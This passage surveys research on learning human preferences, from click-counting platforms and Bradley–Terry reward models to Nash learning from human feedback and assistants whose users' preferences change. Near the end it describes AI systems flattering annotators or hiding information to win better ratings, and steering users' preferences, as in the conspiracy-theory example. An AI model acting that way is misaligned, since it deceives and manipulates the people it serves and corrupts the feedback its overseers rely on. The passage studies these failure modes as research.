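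Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any setting that ends after a limited number of steps. Someone with different values could behave exactly as she does, yet the two would behave differently if both discounted the future in some other way. More data of the same kind won't help, so the observer would need to learn something else about her, for example by asking whether exercise does her any good.

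### A platform that counts clicks

Social media companies infer what users want mainly from what they click on and how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these companies to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away, though refilling it would have been fine if it had held salad.

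In their model, a user has a considered side and an impulsive side. Her considered side gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to go on with probability q. Each item also takes up time that is worth W to her elsewhere. But with probability p, an item hooks her impulsive side, and she moves on to the next one whether or not her considered side wants to. On average:

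items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part comes from the items she wanted to see, and the second from those she saw only because she was hooked. If the net benefit would be negative, she stays away altogether. For example, if v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8:

| Chance that an item hooks her | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
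| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform makes its items harder to resist, she views twice as many and gets less and less out of them, until she suddenly quits. If it had instead made them more interesting, so that q rose to 0.9 and nothing hooked her, she would also have viewed ten items, but with a net benefit of 10. The platform can't distinguish these cases by the length of her visits. The model assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't come from advertising or greed.

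The length of visits can be a good guide to how much users benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no item is very hard to resist and all items are about equally valuable, a platform that maximises viewing will come close to maximising its users' benefit. To find out whether these conditions hold, the platform could ask people how long they had meant to stay. The user who views ten items for no benefit would say they had meant to view five. The platform could also suggest a break and see how many people leave, or check whether fewer people visit as visits get longer.

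The paper contains no data from real users, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. It also assumes that a user really wants what her considered side wants. Most people would probably accept this about crisps, but a platform couldn't learn it from clicks. Someone could argue that the user loves the videos and only claims to regret them because regret sounds more respectable. A survey would settle this only if we had already decided to trust her answers over her clicks.

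## Representing values that are incomplete, circular or changing

Developers of language models also infer what people want from what they choose. Annotators read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers usually use these picks in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a second program, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts which answers annotators will pick. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for writing too differently from before. A later method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but still assumes that a score for each answer can predict which one people will pick.

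### Giving each answer one score

The assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer has a single score, r, and that annotators pick A over B with probability

P(AB) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the exponential choice rule for two options, with λ at 1. It suits a person with one lasting utility function who sometimes makes mistakes, or a rationally inattentive person choosing between options that looked alike before being examined. But training data come from many annotators, and the model treats their disagreements as one person's repeated mistakes.

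Suppose annotators prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. For the reward model to predict these two-to-one odds, A must score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. A would then have to score 2.08 more than itself, so no scores fit. The best-fitting scores predict the right total number of wins for each answer. If annotators compare every pair equally often, each answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and a third with the other, so it wins half overall. All three answers therefore get the same score, and the model predicts even odds for every pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that such a model does no better than guessing on circular preferences.

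Few people have circular preferences, but a group can have them even if none of its members does. In Condorcet's example, three voters rank A, B and C so that two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some set of scores can match the majority's preference in every pair if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. It also shows that cycles arise under mild conditions. For example, if three annotators each rank three answers, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings give a majority cycle.

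The model's top answer can also differ from the majority's choice when there is no cycle. Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, so B wins more often overall and gets the highest score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that fitting scores to many people's choices amounts to using a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an answer a point each time a person ranks it above a rival. B may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but developers who fit scores have adopted this rule whether or not they meant to.

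Many methods still rely on Bradley–Terry or similar models, according to *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026).

### Looking for answers that no rival beats

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) propose replacing scores with a model trained to compare two answers and predict how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. They then look for a policy, meaning a probability of giving each answer, that no other policy beats more than half the time. If two players each choose a policy and try to give the answer people prefer, both choosing this one is a Nash equilibrium.

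In our cycle, a program that always gives A loses to C two-thirds of the time. A program that gives each answer a third of the time wins half of the time against every rival. For example, against a program that always gives A, it wins half of the time when it also gives A, a third of the time when it gives B and two-thirds of the time when it gives C, which averages one half.

Munos and colleagues argue that this policy also reflects disagreement better. Suppose 32% of people prefer A to B, 34% prefer B to C and 34% prefer C to A, and each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. B gets a slightly higher score than A or C, so a program that maximises the score always gives B, although people would choose A over B 66% of the time if those who are indifferent chose at random. If the first group grew to slightly more than a third, the program would switch to always giving A. The equilibrium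 policy gives A and B 34% of the time each and C 32%, and would hardly change if the group grew.

Comparing every pair takes a lot of computing, since 100 answers make 4,950 pairs. The predicted winner can also depend on the order in which the model reads the answers. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by giving each answer several numbers instead of one. With two numbers, each answer is a point on a map, and the strength of preference for A at (a₁, a₂) over B at (b₁, b₂) is

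a₁·b₂ − a₂·b₁

which replaces the difference in scores. If we space A, B and C evenly around a circle of radius 0.89, each beats the next by 0.69, which is the two-thirds cycle. If the points lie on a straight line that misses the centre, we get the Bradley–Terry model back. With enough numbers for each answer, any pattern of pairwise preferences will fit.

These methods require a stable probability of choosing one answer over the other in each pair, but the probabilities don't have to come from a ranking. The methods are therefore compatible with all four views, including the view that many choices don't maximise anything.

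The best objection is that a lottery is a poor way to deal with disagreement. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the equilibrium policy has to randomise when no answer beats all the others. Condorcet's three voters would each get their first choice a third of the time and their last choice just as often. A program that could identify each voter could give all three their first choice every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues for randomising because a program that always gives the same answer can't reflect a lack of consensus. This argument is more persuasive when the program can't tell its users apart.

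Munos and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the method on summarising text, with another language model as the judge. Their test isn't evidence that Google uses the method to train its products.

### Letting people say that they can't compare

Pairwise methods make an annotator choose one of two options even when the annotator cannot rank them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this makes a sensible person look error-prone.

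Suppose one answer to a patient's question scores 3 points higher on frankness, and another scores 2 points higher on kindness. The annotator cares about both qualities but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. Each time she chooses, she gives frankness some weight w and kindness 1 − w, so she picks the frank answer if 3w is more than 2(1 − w), which means w is above 0.4. If w is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, she picks the frank answer two-thirds of the time. A reward model trained on these choices will score the frank answer 0.69 higher and treat her choices of the kind answer as errors. But if one answer were both franker and kinder, she would pick it every time.

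This matters for a program that can either act or ask its user first. Suppose it assigns probability 1 to a plan benefiting her by 4, compared with doing nothing, and estimates that she makes the right choice 90% of the time. Acting is worth 4 and asking is worth 3.6, so it acts without asking. Now suppose it estimates that the plan is equally likely to help her by 10 or harm her by 8. Acting is worth 1 on average. If it asks, she will approve a good plan 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 8 = 4.1, and it asks. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a program that treats its estimate as certain will never ask someone it rates as error-prone, and in 1,000 simulations such programs never asked.

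One proposal is to let annotators answer that neither option is better. The program then learns several utility functions and counts one option as better only if it scores higher on all of them. In a simulation, 100 choices were enough for a program to recover the shape of two hidden utility functions. With this approach, asking the person is never clearly worse than acting without asking, provided she makes no mistakes. If she does make mistakes, the program still has to allow for its own uncertainty.

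This proposal assumes that people have several lasting utility functions but no overall ranking. That seems right for someone choosing between cleaner air and a better computer. But the more things people care about, the less a program can learn about which answer to give. If two answers are equally likely to be ahead on each of ten independent criteria, the chance that one of them is ahead on all ten is 1 in 512. Benavoli and colleagues also expect several utility functions to be harder to estimate than one, so the program will leave more decisions to the person it is meant to help.

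### Imposing axioms on people's answers

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, would correct people's answers instead. They say that people are fairly good at stating rational principles but bad at following them. They think people often break transitivity because they lose track when there are many options, and that a program that learned from those choices would only copy their mistakes.

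One recommended procedure for asking people about their preferences, which Jansen and others published in 2022, uses a program that works out what follows by transitivity after each answer. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the program records that she prefers A to C without asking her. She answers fewer questions, and the final preferences it records can't be circular.

The result can depend on which question the program skips. The car buyer prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. If the program asks about A and B and then about B and C, it ranks C first. If it asks about A and B and then about A and C, it ranks B first. If it asks about B and C and then about A and C, it ranks A first. A mistaken answer can also do more damage when the program skips questions. Suppose someone's true order is A, B, C, but she is first asked about A and C and picks C by mistake. When she then correctly picks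 A over B, the program infers that she prefers C to B and ranks her worst option first.

The procedure assumes that people have a lasting ranking and that violations are mistakes. The findings of Bayle and colleagues give some support to these assumptions for transitivity but not for independence. Imposing independence in the same way would be much harder to justify.

Rodemann and colleagues also describe an experiment that compared two methods of choosing the next word in GPT-2, an old language model. One method produced text statistically closer to human writing, but the other did better on a measure based on coherence and variety, and 66% of human judges found its text more coherent. This disagreement between measures is a good reason to state the criteria in advance, but the researchers still had to ask people which text was better to find out whether the criteria were any good.

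### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences only in narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one thing off against another. They think a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards that suit its role. A good assistant would admit when it doesn't know what a user wants. If the user's options are hard to compare, it would help the user understand them without pretending that one is best. It would let the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it would refuse to help the user harm others.

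They argue that annotators already judge answers by such standards. Developers ask annotators whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it. These questions can have different answers. For example, most users might enjoy a program that reproduces copyrighted stories, but still judge that it shouldn't reproduce them.

Some published training methods already use explicit standards. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and rewrites its answers according to written principles, and then trains on the rewritten versions. Rodemann and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used rule-based rewards to train it to reason. We can't tell from published methods how each company trains its newest models, or how much weight it gives to rules relative to annotators' choices.

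This proposal fits Slovic's view that people construct their preferences when someone asks about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that people construct them from their values and reasons, which are therefore a better guide than the preferences themselves. The main difficulty is that people's judgments about standards can also conflict. One annotator may put honesty first and another kindness, and majority judgments may be circular. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reasonably leave it to society to agree on the standards, but developers will still need a way to combine people's judgments.

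### Serving someone whose preferences change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe another Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. If she has one lasting utility function, one of these instructions is probably a mistake, and the assistant should work out which. If her preferences have changed, it has to choose between her earlier preferences and her present ones. It could also consider what she will want in the future, when she may be glad that it refused, or may have stopped worrying about her health because the assistant soothed her concerns.

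The assistant can therefore affect the preferences by which someone will judge it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who would hate to become a conspiracy theorist but would be happy if he were one. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0, and showing him conspiracy theories is worth −100 the first time and 100 each time after that. Showing him them for three days totals 100, so a program that maximises his satisfaction, judged each day by the preferences he has that day, will convert him. They prove that under fairly weak conditions, if a changed person would be easier to satisfy on average, a program that looks far enough ahead will always do best by changing the person. For example, a change that loses 100 at first and then gains 1 a day breaks even after 100 days.

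They compare eight aims that a designer could choose, and find a serious problem with each:

| What the program aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfying the person at each moment | It makes her easier to satisfy |
| Satisfying the person she ends up as | It can change her in any way that she will later approve of |
| Satisfying the person she was at the start | It stops her from changing her mind, or pushes her into a life she will hate |
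| Satisfying the preferences she would have developed without it | It can't help her develop better ones, and may still influence her |
| Satisfying her at each moment, without affecting how her preferences develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Satisfying her now, without looking ahead | It gives her clickbait |
| Satisfying the preferences that the designer thinks are the right ones | Someone has to decide which are right, and it may still lead her away from them |
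| Doing only what all her possible selves would at least accept over its doing nothing | It may be able to do nothing at all |

Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary recommendation systems to the first aim, because these systems count clicks as they happen. They compare reinforcement learning from human feedback to the second, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. The program can therefore get a better rating by flattering the annotators or hiding information from them.

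Serving the earlier self can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will dislike it once he starts.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a different remedy, leaving gaps in the program's own preferences. Suppose a program gets more reward for easy requests than for hard ones. If its preferences rank the two kinds of request, it has a reason to persuade people to make easy ones. If it has preferences only about how well it handles each request, and none about which request it gets, that reason disappears. They admit that it isn't clear how to build this into a large system.

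Strotz's suggestion about binding oneself offers a compromise for Alice. She could cancel her rule about unhealthy food at any time, but the change would take effect only after a month, so tonight's hunger would have little effect on the decision. This would protect her from her impulses but not from the assistant, which would have a month to influence her.

Carroll and colleagues don't want to rule out all influence, because people often go to a therapist or a teacher in order to change. We could replace Bob's conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which a child hates at first and later loves, and keep the numbers the same. Most people would object to converting Bob but not to teaching the child, so a program can't determine from the numbers alone which changes are acceptable.
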